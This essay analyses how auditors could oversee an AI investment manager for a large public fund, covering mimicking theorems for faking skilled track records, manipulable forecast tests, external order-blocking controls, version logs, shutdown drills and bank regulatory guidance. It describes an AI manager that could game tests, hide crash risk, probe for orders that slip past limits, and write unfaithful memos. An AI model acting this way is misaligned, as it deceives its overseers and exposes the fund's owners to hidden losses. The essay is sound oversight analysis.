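Selling insurance is a legitimate business when the seller knows the odds and keeps reserves, as hurricane insurers do. *Option Strategies*, a paper on the risks of selling options, cites research in which sellers earned unusually high returns for the volatility they bore. It also quotes a letter from the hedge fund manager Victor Niederhoffer, who told his investors that the funds had suffered very large losses after a long period of success. A public fund that sells crash insurance may be earning a fair reward for the risk, but an auditor would err by reporting that reward as skill or by missing a risk that the fund's owners never agreed to bear.

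### How to copy a skilled manager's record

Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, prove how far a mimic can take this. Suppose a skilled manager's fund grows faster than its benchmark by the factors x₁, x₂, … up to x_T over T years, and none of the factors is below 1. A manager without skill can produce exactly the same series with a probability of at least

1 / (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T).

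The mimic doesn't have to know how the skilled manager invests. It only needs a target and a market in options.

The proof is easiest to follow for a single year. Suppose the benchmark for the fund of 1,000 billion is a safe asset, such as government bonds, and the target is 1.02, which means beating the benchmark by 2%.

1. The mimic chooses an unlikely event, such as a sharp fall in share prices on a particular day. It sells contracts that each pay 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't.
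2. It chooses the event so that the market price of a contract is 1 − 1/1.02, or about 0.0196. It sells 1,020 billion contracts and receives 20 billion for them.
3. The fund now holds 1,020 billion, just enough to pay every contract. If the event doesn't happen, the fund keeps all of it and has beaten its benchmark by 2%. If the event happens, the fund loses everything.
4. At a fair price, the probability of the event is equal to the price of the contract, so the mimic survives with a probability of 1 − 0.0196 = 1/1.02, or about 98%.

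In the pricing model that Foster and Young use, shares earn more than bonds on average, so a fall is slightly less likely than the contract's price implies, which is why the theorem includes the words "at least". The mimic can repeat the trade every year with whatever factor it wants to copy, and multiplying the yearly chances of survival gives the formula. If the benchmark consists of shares, the mimic sells contracts that pay in units of the benchmark, and the same argument applies.

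A manager who beats the benchmark by 10% a year for ten years multiplies the fund's value relative to the benchmark by 1.1¹⁰ = 2.59. A mimic without skill can match that record with probability 1/2.59, or about 0.39. For a steady 2% a year over 16 years, the multiple is 1.37 and the probability is about 0.73. Modest claims are therefore easier to fake than large ones, and managers of a fund of 1,000 billion are likely to make modest claims.

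A mimic can add noise to its returns, since a perfectly smooth 2% would look odd when the AI manager reports a standard deviation of 4%. *A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) describes a manager whose scheme raises the fund's return by about 0.33% a month, with random variation, but also creates a 0.33% monthly risk of bankruptcy. The scheme would typically run for about 25 years, during which the returns would look normally distributed. In a t-test, the manager would appear to add about 4% a year, at a very high level of significance.

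No real fund could sell 1,020 billion contracts on one event without moving their price, and few buyers would trust it to pay. Foster and Young chose the trade because its probabilities are easy to calculate, and they concede that an auditor who found it might not be fooled. A more practical mimic could spread similar risks over thousands of positions, such as loans to weak borrowers, which also pay a little extra in most years and lose heavily in a bad one.

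### Why better pay contracts do not solve the problem

A fund might hope to deter mimics by changing how it pays managers. Hedge funds commonly charge a yearly fee of 2% of assets plus 20% of profits above a set rate. In Foster and Young's example, a skilled manager who starts with $100 million and beats the safe return by 10% a year for ten years earns more than $80 million in fees. A mimic copying that record can expect to earn more than $40 million while adding no value on average.

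Some contracts pay a bonus only when the fund passes its previous peak. That doesn't hinder a mimic whose fund rises every year until it collapses. Delaying the bonus until the tenth year doesn't help much either. The mimic still has a 39% chance of collecting it, and the fund would be large by then, so the expected bonus in the example is $43.3 million. Making managers invest their own money in the fund reduces the mimic's advantage no more than the skilled manager's.

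Penalties can't deter a mimic who cares only about average earnings without also deterring skilled managers. Suppose a manager must deposit $1 million and forfeit it if the fund collapses. A skilled manager could instead invest that money independently and have $2.59 million after ten years, so the contract must offer a fee of more than $1.59 million to attract them. The mimic has a 0.386 probability of earning the fee and a 0.614 probability of losing the deposit. It breaks even at a fee of $1 million × 0.614/0.386 = $1.59 million, so any fee high enough to attract the skilled manager also gives the mimic a profit on average.

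*Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010) concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their returns alone. This conclusion applies at least as well to the developer of an AI manager as to a human manager, because the developer may collect fees for years before a hidden risk causes losses.

### What the positions reveal

Both versions of the paper recommend transparency, and an auditor who saw the positions could easily spot contracts whose payout could exceed the fund's assets.

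But a list of holdings isn't always enough. Lo describes a second imaginary fund that never sells an option. It holds 500 securities and trades each one by a rule. In one week the price of one stock falls from $40.25 to $36.50, and the fund raises its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013. When the price recovers, it sells. The rule reproduces the gains and losses of someone who has sold a put option on 10 million shares, but the trades look like ordinary buying of cheap shares.

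To find that risk, the auditor has to know both what the fund holds today and what it would buy or sell if prices changed. A human manager may not be able to predict those trades reliably. With an AI manager, the auditor could in principle run a copy of the system on simulated price falls and record its trades. This would quickly expose the second fund's rule if the copy behaved as the live system would and the auditor tried the right kind of fall.

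### A test that allows for hidden losses

An auditor that can see only the returns can still use a test that a manager who only mimics skill will pass no more often than a chosen error rate. Foster and colleagues built one on Markov's inequality, a result in probability theory. First, the auditor removes the part of the returns that came from interest rates or general market movements. Then it compounds what remains, starting from 1. If the manager has no skill, the final value is at most 1 on average.

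If an unskilled manager had more than a 5% chance of finishing at 20 or above, the average would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1, because the fund's value in the remaining cases cannot be negative. An unskilled manager's average cannot exceed 1, so the chance of reaching 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore report skill at the 5% level only if the fund has grown twentyfold relative to its benchmark. In general, growth by a factor of C gives a p-value of 1/C, where the p-value is the greatest probability that a manager without skill would do as well.

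The mimicking theorem shows why the auditor cannot simply relax this requirement, strict as it seems. If tenfold growth were enough to pass, an unskilled mimic could aim for exactly tenfold growth and succeed 10% of the time.

Foster and colleagues invented a Piggyback Fund to show how their Markov test differs from an ordinary t-test. The fund holds the S&P 500 and adds 2% every six months by risking bankruptcy. Its t-statistic is 17.05, which would be overwhelming evidence of skill in an ordinary test, but it fails the Markov test with a p-value of 0.14.

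The auditor must choose the date of the test in advance. Another invented fund doubles its exposure to the market from 1926 to mid-1968, then bets against the market just as heavily until 2010. Its returns over the whole period are uncorrelated with the market, so the usual correction for market exposure removes nothing. By mid-1968 the fund has grown 226-fold without any skill, and it would pass a test based on its highest value.

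### What the stricter test costs

The AI manager claims to beat its benchmark by 2% a year. At a steady 2%, the fund's relative value reaches 20 after ln 20 / ln 1.02 = 151 years.

The auditor can shorten the wait by calculating what the record would have been if every active return had been multiplied by a fixed factor, as though the fund had borrowed to enlarge its bets. If the returns are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution, and the auditor knows the best factor in advance, the fund passes when its t-statistic reaches √(2 ln 20) = 2.45. With an information ratio of 0.5, the best factor is 12.5 and the expected t-statistic reaches 2.45 after about 24 years.

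Even then the manager has only a 50% chance of passing. It needs about 43 years for an 80% chance, compared with 25 for the ordinary test. Foster and colleagues show that the disadvantage shrinks as the auditor demands stronger evidence. *A Strategy-Proof Test of Portfolio Returns* (Foster and Young, 2012) reports the same pattern for a related test that assumes only that an unskilled manager's returns amount to a fair game.

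The auditor of a public fund would probably have to wait longer than 24 years. With a factor of 12.5, a sudden shortfall of 8% against the benchmark would wipe out the enlarged fund, and a bigger one would make its value negative, so the proof would no longer hold. For a listed company, the auditor can deduct what it would have cost to insure against such losses with options, but nobody sells options on a public fund's active return. Foster and colleagues say that the Piggyback Fund's returns cannot be enlarged in this way because they cannot be insured. Unless the auditor can rule out sudden losses by inspecting the positions, the wait may be closer to 151 years than to 24.

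Their best real example is Berkshire Hathaway, an investment company famous for its long-run performance. After they removed interest and market movements, its shares grew 79-fold between November 1976 and December 2010, which gives a p-value of 0.013. They did not know the best factor in advance, so they averaged the results for factors from 1 to 5. After insurance costs, the average was 1,057, which gives a p-value of about 0.00095.

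But they had picked Berkshire because it was already famous, so they corrected for choosing the best of 500 shares by multiplying the p-value by 500. This gave 0.475, which is no longer significant. If a developer picked an AI manager from 100 versions by their records, the same correction would require the chosen version to grow 2,000-fold relative to its benchmark to pass at the 5% level. That would take 384 years if it beat the benchmark by a steady 2% a year.

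### Asking for probabilities

A fund's return combines thousands of judgments into one number. The auditor could learn more by asking the AI manager for probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a company's profits will rise or a 20% chance that a borrower will default. The auditor could check hundreds of such forecasts each year.

The most familiar check is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration is useful, but it doesn't show that the forecaster knows anything about particular companies. If profits rise at half of all companies, a forecaster can be calibrated by saying 50% every time.

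Scoring rules also reward informative forecasts. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. The forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. One who correctly separates the companies into a group with an 80% chance and a group with a 20% chance scores 0.16 on average.

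The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes. If it believes q and states p, its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term doesn't depend on what the forecaster says, and the first is smallest when p = q.

An auditor can destroy this property by setting a pass mark for the score. Suppose the manager passes a question by scoring below 0.1, and believes that the event has a 60% chance. If it says 60%, it will score 0.16 or 0.36 and fail either way. If it says 70%, it will score 0.09 and pass whenever the event happens, so it has a reason to exaggerate.

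An auditor also can't tell from a score alone how much the manager knows, because they don't know how predictable the events were. A score of 0.25 may be very poor on one set of questions and the best anyone could do on another.

### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster can do well on some checks by offsetting its past errors. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give a simple example. Suppose the auditor checks only that the average stated probability of a rise in the market matches the share of days on which it rose. The forecaster says 50% on the first day. After that, it says 100% whenever its forecasts so far add up to less than the number of rises, and 0% whenever they add up to more. The two totals never differ by more than 0.5, so after 250 days the average forecast is within 0.2 percentage points of the actual frequency of rises,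 even if the forecaster knows nothing about markets.

An auditor would notice that many of the 100% forecasts were wrong. Full calibration requires that, at every stated probability, events happen as often as forecast. No fixed rule can guarantee this, because the market might fall whenever the forecast chance of a rise is 50% or more and rise whenever it is lower. But in 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomises can become calibrated in the long run on any sequence of events.

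One way for a forecaster without skill to pass is to find two neighbouring probabilities, such as 60% and 61%, where the events forecast at 60% have happened too often and those forecast at 61% too rarely. The forecaster then chooses between the two at random, with odds that make its expected errors about the same whether the event happens or not. It can always find either such a pair or a single probability that matches how often the events forecast at it have happened. This is because events forecast at 0% cannot happen too rarely and events forecast at 100% cannot happen too often, so the errors must change direction somewhere in between.

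This helps someone who wants calibrated forecasts, but an auditor cannot tell from calibration alone whether the manager understands the economy.

### Why a cleverer test may not help

Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that, under broad conditions, designing a better test does not solve this problem. Suppose a test ends after a fixed number of periods and would probably pass any expert who knew the true probabilities, whatever they were. Then a forecaster who knows nothing can pass it with almost the same probability, however events turn out. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) restate the result in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*.

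The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. Suppose nature first chooses a process for generating events, which may itself be random, and the forecaster learns what it is. Whatever the process, the forecaster can pass with a probability of at least, say, 95% by reporting it truthfully, because the test passes true experts that often. By the minimax theorem, a basic result in game theory, a player who can randomise in a game of this kind does just as well by committing to a strategy first. So there is a random way of choosing forecasts that passes about 95% of the time against every process, and the forecaster can use it without knowing the true process.

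Pomatto (2019) gives an example in *Testable Forecasts*. The auditor asks the manager for the probability of every possible sequence of ten rises and falls, and passes the manager if it gave the actual sequence a higher probability than a fixed benchmark did. A manager without skill can pick one of the 1,024 possible sequences at random, declare it impossible, and give every other sequence a slightly higher probability than the benchmark does. It fails only if the sequence it picked happens, so it passes with probability 1,023/1,024.

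Olszewski and Sandroni extended the theorem to tests with no fixed end date, and Eran Shmaya did so in 2008 for tests that use infinitely long records. More data therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself. Contracts don't help either if the ignorant expert judges each one by its worst case. Olszewski and Sandroni show that such an expert would accept any combination of reward and penalty that a true expert would accept, much as the mimic did with the deposit.

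These results are less damaging than they first appear. As Sandroni and Shmaya point out, they prove that a way to fake the test exists without showing how to construct it, and for a complicated test the calculation might be impractical. They also depend on three assumptions:

- The test must be likely to pass every true expert, whatever the true probabilities are.
- It must judge the expert only on outcomes so far and on forecasts made along the way.
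- The expert must know the test, or at least the odds with which the auditor will choose among several tests.

### How an auditor can escape the theorems

The auditor of an investment fund can drop the first assumption and lose little. The mimic in Pomatto's example has a likelihood ratio barely above 1, where the ratio is the probability the mimic gave to what happened divided by the probability the benchmark gave. If the auditor instead requires a ratio of at least 20, and the benchmark's probabilities are correct, Markov's inequality again applies, and no method of choosing forecasts has more than a 5% chance of passing. This test fails a true expert who agrees with the benchmark, but a fund has no reason to pay for that expert's advice.

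The test can also work if the auditor can rule out some possible worlds. Suppose the auditor knows that every question has a true probability of at least 60% or at most 40%, and uses 50% as the benchmark. A true expert then has a 95% chance of reaching a ratio of 20 after roughly 520 independent questions. A mimic cannot tell the likely events from the unlikely ones, so its chance of passing, averaged over the possible worlds, is the same as if it were forecasting coin tosses. Whatever strategy it uses, there is at least one of those worlds in which its chance of passing is no more than 5%.

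Pomatto shows that, in general, a set of possible worlds allows a good test if some weighted average of them is very different from every world in the set. In the example, the average is a fair coin, and over a long record no world with probabilities of 60% and 40% looks like a fair coin. He also proves that the best tests compare the expert's likelihoods with those of a hypothetical forecaster who knows only which worlds are possible.

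Some restrictions on the possible worlds don't help in practice. Sandroni and Shmaya consider worlds in which the order of events carries no information, as with repeated tosses of a coin of unknown bias. They construct an infinite test that mimics cannot be sure of passing in these worlds, but mimics can still pass every suitable finite test. An auditor who restricts the possible worlds wrongly may also fail a manager for knowing something the auditor had ruled out.

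The required number of questions also rises steeply as the manager's advantage shrinks. A manager who is right 52.5% of the time on even-odds questions needs about 2,400 of them to have an even chance of reaching 20. At 100 questions a year, this takes 24 years, as long as the best version of the returns test. Asking for probabilities speeds up the audit only if the manager answers many more independent questions than it makes independent bets, and if skill at those questions is evidence of skill at investing.

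Another defense against mimics is to require the expert to state, before any events occur, what it would forecast after every possible history, including the histories that never happen. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test of this kind that a true expert is certain to pass and that no random strategy can be sure of passing. But a mimic can still take any finite list of processes it considers possible and find a strategy that is nearly certain to pass if the true process is on the list.

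No human could write out such a theory, because even 16 quarterly rises or falls require 65,535 forecasts. A stored copy of an AI manager comes closer, because the auditor could give it invented histories and record its forecasts. But real market histories contain far more than rises and falls, and the copy is a complete theory only if the developer doesn't update the live system.

An auditor can weaken the third assumption by keeping the choice of test secret. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that no single strategy can pass every suitable test at once, so a mimic who cannot predict the auditor's choice may be caught. The auditor would have to hide that choice from the developer as well as the AI manager.

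### Does an AI manager have a reason to mimic?

An AI manager may not care about fees or reputation, although its developer does. It could still become a mimic if its training rewarded high returns on records that contained no disasters.

Selection can have the same effect even if no one intends to deceive. Suppose a developer tests 100 versions on 16 years of data. One is skilled, with an information ratio of 0.5, and 89 have no skill. The other ten have drifted into strategies that earn a steady 2% a year by risking ruin. If the same kind of crash would ruin all ten, there is a 73% chance that they all survive the test. If their risks are independent, about seven should survive, and the chance that none survives is about two in a million. The survivors have almost perfectly smooth records, so a developer who ranks the versions by information ratio will choose one of them over the skilled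 version. Correcting for the number of versions tried hardly helps, because the correction accounts for luck that shows up as variation in returns, and these records have almost no variation.

The same process can undermine a test of forecasts. The theorems assume that the forecaster knows the test, but if a developer repeatedly discards the versions that fail it, the remaining version may pass for reasons other than skill, even if no version ever had information about the test. An auditor who wants a test to stay informative should therefore keep it out of training and the choice between versions.

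Foster and Young argue that investors should not care much whether a mimic is a fraud or has fooled itself, because they lose the same amount either way. The distinction matters more to an auditor who must also report on the manager's honesty. An AI manager that has innocently learned to sell crash insurance might say in its memos that it sells protection because this has always been profitable, and a careful auditor would recognise the danger. A deliberate mimic would have a reason to give a different explanation.

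## Reviewing the controls around the manager

Auditors may need decades to judge the AI manager by its results, and a mimic can pass many of their tests. But they can review the controls around the manager in its first year, because that review doesn't require a track record or an opinion on any investment.

### Writing the mandate so that a breach is visible

An auditor cannot report a breach of a rule as vague as "avoid excessive concentration". In the earlier example, the AI manager held 2% of the fund in one company's shares and another 6% through derivatives. If the mandate caps "shareholdings" at 2%, the developer can argue that the manager obeyed it. A cap on total exposure to a company, including derivatives, prevents that argument because any auditor can add the two positions and compare the 8% total with the limit.

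The auditor can assess the mandate from its text and a trial. For the trial, they could invent 50 portfolios, many of them close to a limit, and ask two teams to mark the breaches independently. If the teams disagree about ten portfolios, the wording needs more work before the manager starts. The trial would catch loopholes and vague terms in the limits. It would be much less useful for testing an objective such as the best long-term return at an acceptable risk, because nobody can tell whether a portfolio meets that objective without judging the investments.

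### Enforcing limits outside the AI system

If the limits appear only in the AI manager's instructions, the fund relies on the manager to obey them. Putting separate software between the manager and the market is safer. The software works out what the portfolio would look like after each order and blocks any order that would breach a limit. The manager must not be able to change this software.

The auditor would collect the access permissions, the log of blocked orders and the results of test orders that should fail. They would also compare the approved orders with the records of the custodian, the bank that holds the fund's securities. If the custodian holds shares that no approved order explains, a trade has bypassed the limits. AI agents have already entered systems without authorization. The Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026)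 mentions that rogue agents developed by OpenAI were involved in a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face.

If the software blocks all of 100 randomly chosen forbidden orders, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 3% of such orders. But that figure applies only if forbidden orders arrive at random. A capable manager with a reason to exceed a limit might search for the rare order that gets through, so the auditor should also hire people to look for gaps.

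The software also depends on accurate records. Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, proposes a similar arrangement for AI agents that write code faster than people can review it. People approve a small number of decisions and rules, and automatic checks compare every change with them. Gholinejad reports no measured benefit, but offers a simple model of how outdated knowledge spreads. If each change relies on k recorded facts, and each fact has a probability s of being out of date, the share of changes that rely on at least one outdated fact is

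1 − (1 − s)^k.

Suppose the fund's software checks each order against five facts about a company, such as its owner and its credit rating, and 5% of these facts are out of date. About 23% of the checks would use at least one outdated fact, even if the software had no faults. The auditor therefore has to test the records as well as the software.

### Recording versions and approving changes

The auditor also needs to know which system made each decision and what information it had. The developer can compute a hash of the model's files, a short code that changes if the files change. For each decision, the fund can record the hash, the time and the data supplied in a log that neither the manager nor the developer can edit. The auditor could then catch a developer who replaced the model without telling the fund by recomputing the hashes. Comparing the log with the fund's reports would expose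 forecasts that someone rewrote after the event.

The auditor can use the same log to check whether changes went through approval. If it contains 12 versions and the fund approved 11, one version went live without permission. For each approved version, the auditor would look for a test report and the signature of someone who did not build it. New instructions and memory systems have to count as changes, even if the model stays the same.

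Whoever approves a new version still has to decide whether it is an improvement, and a year of returns would hardly help. The auditor can more easily check how often the old and new versions make different decisions by running both on 1,000 stored cases. If they differ in 300, the old version's track record is a poor guide to how the new one will perform.

### Getting prices from someone else

Suppose 15% of the fund, or 150 billion, is in assets that rarely trade, such as property and private companies. If the AI manager values these assets itself and overstates them by 10%, the fund appears to gain 15 billion. That is 1.5% of its assets, or three quarters of what the manager claims to add in a year. Valuations that move too slowly can also make the active return look steadier than it is, which raises the information ratio.

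Independent valuers reduce this risk. The auditor would check who appoints and can dismiss them, what data they received, and how their valuations compare with the prices at which the fund later sold the assets. Average sale prices well below the last valuations before sale would suggest that the fund had overstated its returns. However, valuers who use the AI manager's cash flow forecasts are not very independent, and ignoring those forecasts may make their valuations less accurate.

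### Stopping the manager

The auditor can check whether people are able to stop the AI manager by watching them do it in an unannounced drill. Staff would withdraw the manager's market access and cancel its open orders while the auditor timed them. The auditor could discover that the only person with the right password was on holiday, or that a second connection to a broker still worked.

Stopping the manager's trades doesn't remove the risks already in the portfolio. A fund that has sold insurance against a crash still has to pay if the crash comes a week after trading stops. The auditor would therefore also ask for a plan to run or unwind the portfolio without the manager.

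A committee that cannot judge the investments may not know when to stop the manager, but it can set a trigger in advance. Suppose it suspends trading if the fund falls 10 percentage points behind its benchmark in a year. If the AI manager's claim is true and its active returns are normally distributed, the fund would fall that far behind in about one year in 740. With no skill and the same volatility, it would do so in about one year in 160. Because a shortfall that large would be rare in either case, it would mainly suggest that the manager was taking more risk than it had reported.

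### Effective challenge

American bank regulators' guidance on financial models does not apply to public funds, but it is a useful precedent because it addresses what a reviewer must be able to do. The Federal Reserve issued the guidance jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and introduced it in a letter known as SR 11-7, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions that rely on wrong or misused model outputs.

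The guiding principle of SR 11-7 is "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve defined as critical analysis by objective, informed parties who can identify a model's limitations and bring about appropriate changes. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus rises when a model goes live has the wrong incentives, and one the traders can ignore lacks influence.

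A public fund's auditor could meet two of these conditions. Law can protect the auditor's independence from the fund and the developer, and public reports can give the findings weight. Competence is harder, because an auditor can have the code, the data and every memo and still be unable to find a flaw in the manager's view of an industry. SR 11-7 requires reviewers to be informed enough to identify limitations, and a less able investor is not that well informed about the manager's best decisions. The same auditor may be well informed about access permissions and change records.

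The other parts of SR 11-7 have the same problem. Validation includes a review of conceptual soundness, in which the reviewer checks that the judgment behind a model's design is well informed and consistent with published research. An AI manager with a conventional design might still have learned strategies that appear in no published research, so the reviewer could approve the design without learning whether the strategies are good. Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened, so the auditor would again have to wait a long time for results. Ongoing monitoring can include benchmarking against another model, but the auditor would then have to establish that model's quality.

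The Federal Reserve planned for cases in which the usual validation tools are unavailable, for example because data are lacking. It says senior managers should then know the model's limitations and consider restricting its use, adjusting its outputs or relying on other models. For a public fund, restricting use could mean giving the AI manager only part of the money.

SR 11-7 also told banks to keep an inventory of models in use, under development or recently retired. A fund could go further and require the developer of its AI manager to log every version it tests. An auditor could then count the trials and use that number to correct a backtest for selection bias.

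### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's new letter is SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it applies to | All that the Federal Reserve supervises, as appropriate to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
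| Who challenges a model | "Objective, informed parties" | "Objective experts" |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | Depends on the model, its use and how it changes |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not treated separately | Outside its scope |

The new wording makes the competence problem plainer because it now requires the reviewer to be an expert. The regulators also accept that, for some models, evaluating the theoretical construction may be less practical than using measures of interpretability or comparing the model with others. Where a design relies heavily on expert judgment, the Federal Reserve recommends quantitative outcomes analysis to evaluate that judgment. This is sensible for a model that predicts thousands of loan defaults a year, but much less helpful for a manager that makes a few large bets.

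Under SR 26-2, a bank's internal auditors evaluate whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective, and generally do not validate models themselves. When the FDIC adopted the 2011 guidance, it similarly expected internal auditors to ensure that effective challenge was taking place. This division of labour would relieve a fund's auditor of judging investments only if the fund could find someone else able to judge them.

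SR 26-2 is voluntary. The regulators will not criticise a bank for departing from it, though they can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices. More importantly for an AI manager, a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must decide on suitable controls for such systems through their own risk management. SR 11-7, by contrast, covered any quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and its examples of use included managing client assets.

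### What regulators have issued since

According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the April guidance, the agencies planned to request information soon on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Meanwhile, by June, supervisors were asking banks directly about "kill switches", according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October, they were also asking what limits banks placed on AI agents and whether banks could track and audit the agents' decisions, the Khaleej Times reported. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a separate request for comments on the FDIC's technology examinations, in which the FDIC mentioned agentic AI as one of the technologies behind new threats.

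On 4 November the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a framework for its bank examiners. The title is misleading for readers interested in superhuman managers. Following an executive order of October 2026, *Super Intelligence* uses the term for everything the government used to call artificial intelligence, along with its promise and rapidly advancing capabilities. The term covers ordinary chatbots as well as advanced agents.

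Examiners may judge a system's risk by the consequences of failure, its authority and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative tiers of risk. An AI manager with authority over 1,000 billion would clearly belong in the highest.

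Many of the OCC framework's controls resemble those a fund's auditor would want. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists restrictions on permissions, records for reconstructing significant actions, and procedures for suspending a system. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that validating a system once may not be enough when updates or new prompts can change its behaviour. The law firm also raises the question of whether human overseers have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. A fund can grant authority and test the ability to intervene in a drill, but supplying enough information is harder when the overseers cannot tell a good decision from a bad one.

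The framework creates no new requirements for banks. As Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) points out, it mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. An auditor could borrow its list of controls, but the fund's owners would have to make them compulsory.

### What public audit offices recommend

The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published a white paper, *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, in 2020. It lists questions for public auditors to ask about a system's data, development, performance and use. The offices warn that developers often focus on numerical measures of performance and neglect legal compliance, transparency and fairness. They also see a risk that public bodies will buy systems they do not understand.

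They expect auditors to learn the principles of machine learning, and to understand code and software tools if they want to test a system in depth. These skills would help an auditor find future data in a backtest or a gap in the version log. Most audit offices could acquire them through training or recruitment, but they would not make anyone a better investor than the AI manager. Many public uses of machine learning are also easier to check than investments, because an investigator can establish, for example, whether a benefit claim was valid.

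### From sound controls to sound judgment

A board that receives a clean report on the controls may conclude that the manager's decisions were good. Spelled out, the reasoning is:

1. The controls worked throughout the year.
2. If the controls worked, the manager pursued the mandate's objective and stayed within its limits.
3. A manager that pursues the right objective within its limits, with an approved model and accurate data, makes sound decisions.
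4. Therefore, the manager's decisions were sound.

The auditor can test whether the controls worked. If the mandate states its limits precisely, the controls can also show that the manager stayed within them. But they do not show that it pursued the mandate's objective. Suppose the manager's training rewarded it for portfolios that a committee would approve quickly, so it chooses familiar companies over slightly better unfamiliar ones. Every order is within the limits and comes from the approved version of the manager. If this costs the fund 0.3%, or 3 billion, a year, the returns would not reveal it either, because at a standard deviation of 4% the shortfall would take about 710 years to reach a t-statistic of 2.

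Pursuing the right objective does not guarantee sound decisions either. An AI manager might seek the best long-term return but buy long-dated bonds because it has misunderstood what drives inflation. This could happen even with accurate data, complete tests and genuine approval. The Federal Reserve acknowledges in SR 26-2 that material model risk can remain even after rigorous validation.

Good controls may still be evidence of skill, because careful developers probably build better managers, but the evidence is weak. Suppose 5% of candidate managers are skilled, and 80% of the skilled ones have good controls, compared with 60% of the others. Good controls then raise the probability of skill from 5% to about 6.6%. Once developers know that auditors check the controls, nearly all of them will install good ones, and even this small increase will shrink.

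An auditor learns more from bad controls than from good ones. If nobody can establish which version of the manager made a decision, or if the manager values its own holdings, the auditor cannot trust the track record.

### How much damage controls can prevent

Despite these objections, controls are worth having even if they don't prove skill, because they can cap what the fund loses if the manager turns out to be bad. If the AI manager may invest only 200 billion of the fund, and may not borrow or use derivatives, it cannot lose more than 200 billion. A ban on selling options and similar contracts would also stop the simplest trades that mimics use. An auditor can check that the manager follows both rules without understanding its investments.

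Limiting how much the manager controls protects the fund, but it costs money if the manager is skilled. At a 2% active return, a manager with 200 billion adds 4 billion a year instead of the 20 billion it would add with 1 trillion. The fund's owners have to choose how much of the possible gain to give up, and they have a reason to start small because the auditor doesn't know how skilled the manager is.

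Limits also protect the fund only against dangers that the people who set them foresaw. Under a cap of 2% per company, the manager could still put the whole fund into 50 companies that all depend on demand for data centres. If their share prices all halved at once, the fund would lose 500 billion without breaching the cap.

### What the auditor could sign

Auditors have standard forms for expressing different degrees of confidence. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial accounts, allows them to provide reasonable or limited assurance. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and requires enough evidence to state a positive opinion, such as "the controls operated effectively throughout the year". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only that nothing came to their attention to suggest a serious problem. If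 an auditor cannot obtain enough evidence and the possible effects are both material and pervasive, they issue a disclaimer of opinion, which states that they express no opinion.

An auditor could reasonably sign at the higher level of assurance on the controls, because they could test order blocking, version logs, change approvals, pricing sources and the shutdown procedure over a full year. The opinion should list the limits it covers and exclude any that the mandate leaves vague. If the fund introduced the controls only in November, the auditor could give an opinion on their design but not on whether they had worked all year.

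The auditor should issue a disclaimer of opinion on the manager's judgment or refuse the engagement at the outset. ISAE 3000 requires suitable criteria, which are standards that allow reasonably consistent evaluation of the subject. A less able investor has no such criteria for testing the claim that the manager invested wisely.

Limited assurance would not meet the ISAE 3000 requirement that even limited assurance be meaningful. The auditor could truthfully report that nothing had come to their attention, but an auditor who cannot recognise a bad strategy will rarely have anything to report. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the strategy is unsound, and the auditor would notice this only 5% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a year in which the auditor finds nothing, the probability that the strategy is unsound falls only to about 49%.

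In an opinion on controls, a fund's auditor should avoid the phrase "reasonable assurance the model is operating as intended", because the public could easily read it as a promise that the AI manager invests well. The phrase appears in the FDIC's *Model Governance* (2005), an article for bankers, as one benefit of good governance.

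## Whether the manager's stated reasons can be relied on

The AI manager writes a memo for every decision, and an auditor who cannot vouch for its judgment from results or controls may hope to learn more from the memos. A memo can be persuasive, correct about the world, or faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the decision. It may have one of these properties and lack the others.

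### A sale of government bonds

Suppose the AI manager sells 10 billion of one country's government bonds. In a memo, it attributes the sale to a rise in the government's debt from 60% to 75% of national income in three years. The figures are right and the investment committee finds them convincing, but the memo is unfaithful because it doesn't give the manager's actual reason. The manager sold because trading volumes showed a pattern that had come before earlier falls in bond prices, and it would have sold even if the debt had stayed at 60%.

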